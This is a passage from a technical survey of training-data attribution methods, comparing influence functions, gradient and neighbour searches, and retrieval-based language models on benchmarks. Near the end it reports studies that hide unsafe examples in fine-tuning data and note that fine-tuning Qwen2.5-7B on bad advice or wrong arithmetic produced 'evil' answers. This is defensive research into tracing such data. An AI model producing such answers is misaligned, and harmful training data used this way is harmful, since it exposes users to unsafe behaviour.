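Similarity of representations does badly on the LDS. In *TRAK*'s experiments on CIFAR-10 and the same language task, it couldn't make meaningful predictions about retrained models. This may be partly because plain similarity ignores labels, so a similar example from another class gets credit even if it counts against the prediction. *LoRIF* found that methods' LDS closely tracked their results on a test that trains a model further on the top-ranked examples, except for similarity of representations. A low LDS may therefore be weak evidence of how good a neighbour search's first few results are.

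### Differentiating through training

In neural networks, influence functions only approximate $g_i$. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. The calculation works backwards:

1. Find how the test output depends on the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch of examples from the last training step, and calculate how each example's weight in that step affected the output.
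3. Work out how the output depends on the parameters before that step.
4. Repeat for each earlier step, and add up every example's contributions.

The method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular run would have turned out with different data. Most other methods predict an average over runs.

After random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were dropped, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Those methods were TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function with approximate curvature. Both are designed to predict average behaviour, whereas MAGIC predicts the behaviour of a single run, which may account for part of the gap. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in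 loss, which a high LDS doesn't require.

MAGIC still adds scores. It follows every step of training, but only for weights very close to those of the full training set, so it captures neither the curved response to one example nor interactions. For the mislabelled point E, an exact derivative gives the same 0.72 as the influence function, because the small logistic model already satisfies the influence function's assumptions. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS fell as they dropped more of the data, up to 20%, and attribute this to curvature in the space of weights. To capture these effects, a method therefore has to consider training sets that differ substantially from the original, not just model the training process.

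The method has two practical limits. Each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is about 15 minutes on a single A100 processor. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights don't make the derivative change abruptly, and many standard training procedures aren't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and use the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the influence of the data in those steps.

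### A path from a baseline dataset

*Integrated Influence* starts from the observation that leave-one-out influence gives no credit to an example whose neighbours could replace it. It illustrates this with a regression in which removing a training point close to the test point leaves the fitted curve unchanged. The paper treats the resulting zero influence as a false attribution. The zero correctly measures the effect of removing that one point, as it did for B on the four-point line, but it doesn't measure the support that the point and its neighbours provide together.

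Instead of removing examples, the method changes their labels gradually:

1. Train the model a little further to make it worse on the test input, while keeping its loss on the training data low.
2. Use the altered model's predictions for the training examples as their baseline labels.
3. Move all the labels from the baseline to their true values in several small steps, updating the model at each step.
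4. At each step, estimate how each example's change of label affects the test loss, and add up these effects over the whole path.

With enough steps and exact updates, the scores of all the training examples add up to the difference in test loss between the baseline and the real dataset. The influence function is a special case with a single step, and under squared error its baseline labels are the model's own predictions. It therefore gives a score of zero to an example the model fits perfectly, because that example's label wouldn't change.

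Because the method recalculates the derivatives along the path, it can follow a curved response. It also reflects some interactions, since the other examples' labels change at the same time. But it again produces one number per example, and the paper sums these numbers to predict the effect of subsets. Two copies of A would get equal shares of the credit, which is better than zero, but their scores still wouldn't show that removing one copy is harmless while removing both is harmful.

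Integrated Influence improved on the influence function more in some experiments than in others. In linear regressions on artificial data, where the influence function's assumptions hold, the two methods had almost the same LDS when the training labels had little noise (0.859 and 0.856). With noisy training labels and nearly noiseless test labels, Integrated Influence scored 0.768 and the influence function 0.423. This is probably because the experiments measured squared error. When the model is already close to the right answer, the slope of the squared error is small, so a first-order estimate misses most of the change.

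For a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, Integrated Influence had a correlation of 0.164, compared with 0.138 for TracIn, 0.112 for TRAK and 0.104 for the influence function. All four methods predicted the order of the retrained models poorly. Training noise might explain the low correlations, but a shortage of subsets doesn't, because the correlations were calculated from 5,000 retrained models.

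### Variation between training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues relax a different assumption, that an example's influence is a change in a single output. Their method, distributional attribution, estimates how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. It can score the change in the average or variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the example.

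To avoid retraining, the method takes models from several ordinary runs, shifts each model's parameters by the estimated effect of removing a training example, and compares the outputs before and after the shift. The estimate can come from differentiating through training or from an influence function. Either way, it is a first-order estimate, so the method doesn't capture any curvature in how the parameters respond to an example's weight, and the estimated shifts for a group of examples add up within each run.

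However, the final scores need not add up. Suppose that half of all training runs give a test input a score of 1 and the other half give it −1, so the variance is 1. Removing either example X or example Y changes these scores to 1.5 and −1.5, which raises the variance by 1.25. To first order, removing both changes the scores to 2 and −2, which raises the variance by 3 instead of 2.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the formula for variance, not from an interaction between X and Y during training. The average score stays at zero in every case, so X and Y have no influence by the usual measure.

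Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the approach on a concrete-strength regression dataset by removing a fixed part of the training data. The predicted distributions were closer than the original ones to those from actual retraining, in both average and Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, the method found examples whose removal reduced the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed this. The ordinary LDS measures only average effects and would not reflect such a result, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of it for variance and Wasserstein distance.

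They also offer a reason why influence functions sometimes work for neural networks. They prove that if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles into a local minimum, the derivative through training approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. This is compatible with MAGIC's large lead over EK-FAC, because ordinary training stops after a fixed number of steps, often before it has settled, and EK-FAC also approximates the curvature.

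### Adding a term for each pair

The most direct way to repair a sum is to include the interactions. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing a group $S$ from $N$ training examples as

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S.$$

Here $f$ is the measured quantity, usually a loss, and $H_f$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The vector $u_S$ is the sum of the parameter shifts that influence functions predict for the members of the group, before division by $N$. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second term has one part for each pair of examples and one for each example paired with itself. These self-pairs capture some of the non-linear response to a single example.

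In logistic regression, the interaction term for a pair of training examples is the product of their residuals and a curvature-adjusted similarity. The term is positive if the examples are similar in this sense and share a label. When the measured quantity is a loss, a positive term means the examples are redundant, so adding both to the training set helps less than the sum of their separate effects. If similar examples have different labels, the term is negative and they complement each other, because together they indicate where the boundary should be.

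Heo and colleagues tested the estimate by removing groups of similar examples and retraining, with six combinations of dataset and model. Their method had the highest rank correlation with the actual change in average test loss in all six. Its correlation was up to 0.67 higher than that of summed scores from ordinary influence functions, which had a correlation near zero in the hardest cases. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well as those from ordinary influence functions. Choosing groups of similar examples made the test hard for additive methods, but a list of neighbours is also such a group, so the result is directly relevant to neighbour searches.

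The correction accounts only for curvature in the measured quantity and still treats the parameter shifts as additive. A linear model's score has no curvature in the parameters, so the correction is zero when one measures the score instead of the loss. It therefore can't fix the error in the example with two copies of A. An older method by Basu and colleagues accounts for curvature in how the parameters respond, which is closer to what is needed there, but it was unstable in these experiments.

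Redundancy also matters when choosing training data. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influences gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Accounting for pairs of examples raised the average to 66.9. Two methods that selected by similarity averaged 61.1 and 61.8, but both beat the pairwise method on a set of simple arithmetic problems, probably because those problems are all alike.

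### Scoring whole sets

Tailor and colleagues score a set of examples directly, by the uncertainty that its removal adds. They call this the information loss:

$$I(S) = \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D],$$

where $f_*$ is the model's output for the test input, $D$ the training set and $\mathcal{H}$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary trained network gives a single output with no uncertainty attached. They therefore replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and use the network's gradients to measure how similar two inputs are.

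To see how this handles duplicates, suppose two identical training examples are the only ones whose gradients overlap with those of the test input. With a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the inverse of the variance is 21 with both copies present, 11 with one and 1 with neither. The information loss is half the logarithm of the ratio of variances, so it is 0.32 for removing one copy and 1.52 for removing both. The joint loss is more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

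When building a set from scratch, the method instead picks the example that most reduces uncertainty, then repeats the search given what it has already picked. In the same case, the first copy reduces the entropy by 1.20 and the second by only 0.32, so the method may next pick an example that covers something new. An ordinary ranking by similarity would place the two copies side by side.

This method scores a set of examples as a whole, so within the Gaussian process it captures the full effect of removing the set, including interactions among any number of examples. But it measures uncertainty rather than the prediction itself. Once the network's gradients are fixed, the score doesn't depend on the training labels, so it can't be used to predict which way the prediction would move. The score also relies on the existing network's gradients, which might change if the network were retrained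 without the set.

How much redundancy the method recognises depends on the noise variance, which the user has to choose. Tailor and colleagues prove that for very high noise, the score of a set approaches

$$\frac{1}{2k_{**}\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S} k(x_i, x_*)^2,$$

where $k$ is the gradient similarity, $k_{**}$ the test input's similarity to itself and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. This is a sum of separate scores again, and it ranks training examples by the size of their similarity to the test input. With enough noise, the method turns into a fixed neighbour search.

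A ranking that ignores redundancy can produce a poor small training set. In one experiment, each method chose 500 CIFAR-10 photographs to train a new network. Accuracy was 35.3% with step-by-step selection, 30.8% with random choice, 23.2% with influence functions and 15.7% with TRAK. Similarity of representations also did worse than random choice. Much of the problem was that the rankings favoured a few classes. Taking equal numbers from every class improved their results considerably, but they still did worse than step-by-step selection.

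### Fitting interactions from retrained models

The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues draw on 300,000 networks retrained on different subsets, but the datamodels are linear, so they still give each image one fixed score. Evaluating subsets captures interactions only if the fitted function can represent them.

Heidari and colleagues use a function that captures interactions between groups of training data. With $d$ groups there are $2^d$ possible subsets, far too many to try, and giving every combination its own coefficient would require $2^d$ coefficients. They therefore assume that the coefficients follow a compact pattern, such as a sum of a few products with one factor per group. The formula for the two copies of A has this form, since $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$ equals $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)$.

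The test used a small network that had to apply three arithmetic steps in a row. Twenty-four groups of training data taught the steps, and several groups taught the same one, so the data contained both redundancy and complementarity. The methods were given results from networks retrained on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets of these groups. Lower numbers in the table are better. The last column shows the error in predicting the effect of removing every group that teaches a particular step.

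| Fitted function | Error on new random subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Best compact function | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The function with pairs and triples halved the linear function's error on random subsets but was clearly worse at predicting the effect of removing a whole redundant group together. This supports the concern about the LDS.

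Heidari and colleagues designed that task to have strong interactions, and the benefit was smaller on other tasks. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music, the linear function explained 0.58 of the variation and a single compact function explained 0.67. On news classification, a compact function estimated each group's importance only slightly better than the linear function with 128 retrained models, and simpler functions did better across the full range of budgets. Interactions may therefore matter less in ordinary classification. But these experiments treated large groups of data as single units, so redundancy among the examples within a group, where near-duplicates often are, would not have shown up.

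## Retrieving neighbours in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. This is classification with tens of thousands of classes, so the idea of a neighbourhood still applies. The decision boundary between two tokens is where they are equally likely, and a late layer provides a representation of the text so far.

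For a language model, every position in a training text is a separate example, with the text up to that point (the prefix) as the input and the next token as the label. An article of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies about 1,000 examples, and a neighbour search may return just one of them.

### The nearest-neighbour language model

Khandelwal and colleagues built this search into a language model in 2020. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, describe how it works:

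1. Run a collection of text through a trained language model. For each position $i$, store the prefix's representation $h_i$ together with the token $w_i$ that came next.
2. To predict the next token of a new text $x$, compute its representation $h(x)$ and find the nearest stored representations.
3. Let the retrieved examples vote for their next tokens, with closer examples counting more.
4. Mix the vote with the network's own probabilities.

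In symbols, the vote and the mixture are

$$p_{\text{vote}}(w \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} e^{-\mu \lVert h(x) - h_i\rVert^2}, \qquad p(w \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{network}}(w \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{vote}}(w \mid x),$$

where the sum covers only the retrieved examples, $\mu$ sets how quickly a vote fades with distance, and $\lambda$ is the network's share.

Suppose the text so far is "The wolf lives in the", and the network alone gives "forest" a probability of 0.50. The search returns three training prefixes, with values of 1, 2 and 3 for $\mu$ times the squared distance. The first two continue with "forest" and the third with "zoo", so "forest" gets 0.91 of the vote. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the mixed probability of "forest" is 0.60. The nearest example contributes 0.17 of this, but deleting it from the store lowers the probability only to 0.56, because the second example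 then gets most of the vote.

Retrieved examples affect this model's output by construction, but the whole store can contribute at most 0.25 to any token's probability when $\lambda$ is 0.75. The rest comes from the network's weights.

An ordinary language model has no such voting step. The same search can still find the training prefixes whose representations in the model are most similar to that of the current text, but the model doesn't use those examples to compute its output. Steerling-8B offers its users roughly this kind of search. Madsen and colleagues consider the resulting list meaningful if the encoder used for retrieval also feeds into the prediction.

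### Neighbours that disagree with the network

A store built from the network's own training text can be used to check whether the retrieved neighbours reflect the network's predictions. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a store for a 16-layer network trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Adding the neighbours' vote lowered perplexity from 20.13 to 16.92, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average.

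This improvement is a problem for anyone who wants to use neighbours to explain an ordinary language model. If the neighbours' vote always matched the network's own prediction, mixing the two would change nothing, so the nearest training examples, measured in the network's own representations, must support a partly different prediction.

Chiang and colleagues tested one suggested reason, that the network's last layer can't express some of the distributions that a vote can. They searched for a representation that would make the last layer reproduce the mixed prediction and found close matches, with a perplexity of 16.76, so the last layer wasn't the obstacle. They don't know why the earlier layers fail to produce such representations.

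The Macondo dataset tests how language models handle over-specified training text, meaning text with details that have no bearing on what follows. It describes 500 invented villagers with one to five children each. Every training sentence includes an irrelevant detail, as in "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentences leave the detail out. A perfect model would divide its probability equally among a villager's children, giving an average log-probability of −0.96 per name. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL (2019) reached −2.78 at its best, and −2.47 with retrieved neighbours. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.08, compared with 0.38 for a perfect model.

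Neighbours therefore helped a little, but only in some cases. At that point in training, they slightly lowered the probability of the right name for villagers with one child. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Chiang and colleagues tested without neighbours, also failed to generalise on a conversational version of the dataset. They suggest that language-model training has a fundamental limit, but these models are now old, and the experiments can't establish that current ones share the weakness.

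The most useful result for attribution is that the gain didn't require looking up any examples. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict the stored next token from the stored representation, then used its prediction in place of the vote. These are the perplexities:

| | Network alone | With neighbours | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | 19.66 | 17.69 | 10.76 |
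| WikiText | 20.13 | 16.92 | 18.68 |

The small network used less than 4% of the storage that retrieval needed. It clearly beat retrieval on Macondo but recovered less than half of retrieval's gain on WikiText. However, it returns no list of neighbours, because the stored examples now affect the output only through the network's weights, and so the original attribution problem returns.

### Copying the neighbours' text

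NEST, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, goes further than voting and copies stretches of retrieved text into the output. They combined it with Llama-2-Chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Storing a representation for every token of a large collection takes a great deal of space, so NEST first narrows the search:

1. Fetch 40 passages related to the prompt, using both word overlap and an embedding model.
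2. Run those passages through the language model and build a small store from them.
3. Mix the neighbours' vote with the network's probabilities, giving the vote more weight when the nearest neighbour is much closer than the furthest one retrieved.
4. If the retrieval is confident enough, propose the passage's next several tokens instead of just one.
5. Check the proposed tokens in order, and discard everything from the first rejected token onwards.

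The check is lenient. In the main experiments, NEST always keeps a copied token if its mixed probability is at least a twentieth of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, for example, a copied token with a probability of 0.03 is kept. NEST's output is easier to trace partly because the method changes what the model writes.

On two tasks, answering questions and writing short biographies, NEST took between 33.2% and 95.5% of its tokens from the collection. The lowest figure came from a version that also put retrieved passages into the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model copied the most, over 93% on both tasks, while the 70-billion-parameter model copied about 59%. The average copied span ranged from 3 to 28 tokens across models and tasks. A span of 28 tokens usually identifies a source, but a span of three may appear in thousands of documents.

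For these tokens, NEST can identify the exact document it copied from, which no influence estimate can do. But Li and colleagues supplied that document separately, in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and it may not have been in Llama 2's training data. The model also may not have needed the document to produce the fact. NEST raised the largest model's share of correct answers on the question task only from 50.1% to 51.6%, so the model could probably have answered many of those questions without it. The gain was larger for biographies, where a factual accuracy score rose from 34.2 to 41.6.

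### Whole datasets in the prompt

*Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms for attributing a model's answers to whole datasets. Both measure how the answers change when the prompt includes text from a dataset.

The first, the Shapley Context Method, assumes that a dataset the model has already learned from will change its answer less than an unfamiliar one:

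1. Ask a question without any added text, and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with text from each combination $S$ of the datasets, and record how similar each new answer is to the original one. Call this similarity $s_S$.
3. For dataset $k$, average the change $s_{S \cup \{k\}} - s_S$ over the combinations without it, using Shapley weights.
4. Average the result over many questions.

The second algorithm, Context Mixture Factorization, treats the model as a blend of imaginary specialists. Let $p_0$ be a general language model and $p_k$ a model that knows only dataset $k$. Without added text, the probability of a "yes" answer is

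$$p = \pi_0 p_0 + \pi_1 p_1 + \dots + \pi_K p_K,$$

and with text from dataset $k$ it is assumed to become $\pi_0 p_0 + (1-\pi_0) p_k$. The shares $\pi_k$ are the attribution scores. The algorithm alternates between fitting the shares and fitting the specialists' answers until the formulas match the observed probabilities as well as possible.

Asking more questions doesn't by itself determine the shares. With $m$ questions there are $m(K+1)$ observed probabilities, but $m(K+1)$ unknown specialist answers and $K$ free shares. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions exist and add penalties that favour equal shares and specialist answers near one half.

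The experiments used yes/no questions and four models: GPT-4, Bloomz, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. Both algorithms scored the question set BoolQ, which comes with relevant passages, against five collections of Wikipedia text on subjects such as chemistry and law. BoolQ scored highest with both, at 0.48 to 0.59 with the first and 0.59 to 0.62 with the second. None of the Wikipedia collections scored above 0.12.

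BoolQ was a stand-in for training data, since nobody outside the companies could confirm that all four models had trained on it. A better test uses a dataset that the models can't have seen. FakeQ, an altered version of BoolQ, scored 0.28 to 0.36 under the first algorithm, while the Wikipedia collections scored at most 0.09. A new set of questions about the 2024 Olympics also scored higher than all five collections. Language models almost always train on Wikipedia, so in both cases unseen text scored higher than text that the models had very probably seen. The scores seem to depend heavily on whether the text is relevant to the question.

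The first algorithm's scores also don't fit its formula. Shapley values must add up to the similarity with all the datasets in the prompt minus the similarity with none. With no datasets, the algorithm compares the original answer with itself, so that similarity is as high as possible. The scores should therefore add up to zero or less, but the published scores for Bloomz add up to 1.

The strongest evidence for the approach comes from fine-tuning. Training Bloomz on the Olympic questions raised their score from 0.08 to 0.75, and the rise for Phi-3-mini was almost the same. The scores therefore respond to training, even if they can't be compared across datasets. Three methods for making the models forget the questions lowered the scores again. The paper's text describes adversarial samples as the most effective method, but its figures show the lowest scores after training on random labels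 (0.22 for Bloomz, compared with 0.30 for adversarial samples).

Because whole datasets don't fit into a prompt, a separate embedding model picks three relevant chunks of text. Neither algorithm searches a neighbourhood in decision space or removes training examples. Leaving a dataset out of the prompt doesn't undo the model's earlier training on it.

### What the citations support

Pang and colleagues cite all three works in connection with neighbour space retrieval, but the works do quite different things:

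| | Fotouhi and colleagues | NEST | Chiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the model's own representations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searches text known to be training data | Only after fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Identifies individual examples | No | Yes | Yes, when it uses neighbours |
| Retrains without some examples | No | No | No |

The survey's remark about processing one subset after another fits the Shapley Context Method, which took about six hours in the experiments, while the second algorithm took about an hour and a half. The survey's label "black-box" fits both algorithms but not the other two works, which need the model's internal representations. The claim about non-linear effects also has some support, because the Shapley method scores combinations of datasets as wholes and can therefore register interactions between texts in the prompt, although the mixture model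 rules such interactions out.

None of the three supports the survey's claim about removing or altering training examples, the claim that matters most for attribution. NEST and the nearest-neighbour model let us measure the effect of deleting an example from a store, but no experiment here compares that effect with the effect of deleting the example from the network's training data.

### When a prompt can stand in for training

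In theory, putting an example in a prompt may resemble training on it. Under simplifying assumptions, a model that attends to the example behaves as if it had taken a step of gradient descent on it. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how far the resemblance holds. Their probing score for a training example is the share of test examples whose correct answer becomes more likely when the training example is in the prompt.

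They compared this score with the dot product of gradients and with the effect of training on the example for one step. The test examples were instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the training examples came from four sources. The table shows rank correlations, first for Pythia-1B and then for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training examples | Probing and gradients | Training step and gradients |
|---|---|---|
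| Alpaca instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Questions alone | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Unstructured text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.65, 0.63 |

Probing results correlated with gradients only when the training and test examples were the same kind of task. Even within one task, the correlation fell as the content of the examples became less similar. When the tasks differed, more similar content didn't raise it. Gradients predicted the effect of a training step fairly well in all these cases, so the mismatch is between the effects of prompting and training.

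Where the conditions hold, probing saves computation. Scoring all of Alpaca with Pythia-1B took 10 GPU hours, compared with 90 for gradients. The two methods also chose similarly useful data. Judges preferred the best model fine-tuned on examples chosen by probing over the original model 62.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for examples chosen by gradients. But these scores are averages over a test set, so the agreement may not extend to a single prediction. In a simpler experiment with linear regression, the agreement broke down as the number of examples in the prompt grew, possibly because of group effects.

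These results don't transfer to Fotouhi and colleagues' Shapley Context Method, where a changed answer means almost the opposite. Jiao and colleagues estimate how much the model would gain from training on an example now, so they rate the example highly if it improves the answer. Fotouhi and colleagues want to find out what the model has already learned, so they rate a dataset highly if it leaves the answer unchanged. A fact the model has learned well would score low on the first measure and high on the second.

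### Neighbours and gradients since 2025

More recent comparisons test neighbour searches on ordinary language models, which produce their output without retrieval. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, mainly because gradients for larger ones take too much computation.

Schoenegger and Roth, who found little agreement between methods that use different sources of information, also inspected 60 pairs of neighbourhoods by hand. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and looked at the five training examples nearest to a given one. BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, often retrieved examples because they shared instructions repeated across many prompts. Gradients, the model's final representations and a separate embedding model often grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff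 date. These topics are unrelated, but the model does not solve a task in either case. A neighbourhood in a language model may therefore reflect the kind of response the model gives more than the topic of the text.

*DATE-LM* allows a more direct comparison. In its test with planted false facts, the researchers also counted how many of the altered examples each method found. LESS is a gradient method that adjusts for the optimiser used in training. The first number in each cell is the share of relevant examples in the top 50 (higher is better). The second is how often the model still gave the false answer after retraining without the top ten examples for each subject (lower is better).

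| Model | BM25 | Representations | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.31, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.55, 0.28 | 0.58, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.23 |

On the largest model, representation similarity and gradient cosine found the relevant examples equally often. Removing the examples chosen by gradient cosine almost eliminated the false answers, while removing those chosen by representation similarity left a fifth of them. But LESS, which also uses gradients, did slightly worse than representation similarity on this model, and a plain gradient dot product did worst of all, at 0.33.

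The researchers tested only prompts that had produced the false answer in all five trial runs, so every rate started at 1, and ordinary differences between training runs would lower it for any method. They didn't report a control with random removals. The gap between 0.20 and 0.01 is probably too large to be noise, but the small gaps for Pythia-1B may be noise.

An older fact-tracing test gave an even sharper contrast. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 ranked 87% of the texts that state a fact in its top 50, while LESS ranked only 4% there. Yet removing LESS's top ten examples lowered accuracy more. After retraining, the model still answered correctly 29% of the time without LESS's top ten and 39% without BM25's. LESS may have found influential examples that don't state the fact. It may also have picked examples that taught the model how to answer such questions in general, and removing those would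 lower accuracy on other facts too.

Similarity of representations also ranked harmful training data better than LESS did, but removing the examples LESS ranked highest left fewer successful attacks. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and ranked them with Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one, similarity scored 0.989 and LESS scored 0.627. For each method, they then removed the top 30 examples and retrained the model. On three safety tests, attacks succeeded 29%, 80% and 74% of the time after removal by similarity, compared with 23%, 72% and 55% after removal by LESS.

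Similarity also depended heavily on style. Adding examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request lowered the score for representations from 0.989 to 0.585, because many of the refusals ranked among the unsafe examples. The score for LESS fell to 0.372. The score for Wildguard, a model built to detect harmful content, barely changed (0.827 to 0.817).

Neighbours did as well as gradients or better at selecting useful training data. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data selected for each of three tasks. Accuracy averaged 63.0% with a weighted form of representation similarity, 61.2% with the gradient-based method LESS and 61.8% with random selection. These differences are small, and choosing data that will help a model is a different problem from explaining an output it has already produced.

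Kowal and colleagues found that the best method also depends on how closely the training data resembles the behaviour under study. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that was half harmless and half bad, such as poor medical advice or incorrect mathematics, then filtered out the examples that seemed most responsible for "evil" answers to unrelated questions. Their activation-based scores beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. With incorrect mathematics, the simplest activation score sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and gradient methods were more reliable. A wrong sum does not resemble an evil answer, so a search for similar examples can miss it even if training on it helped to produce that answer.
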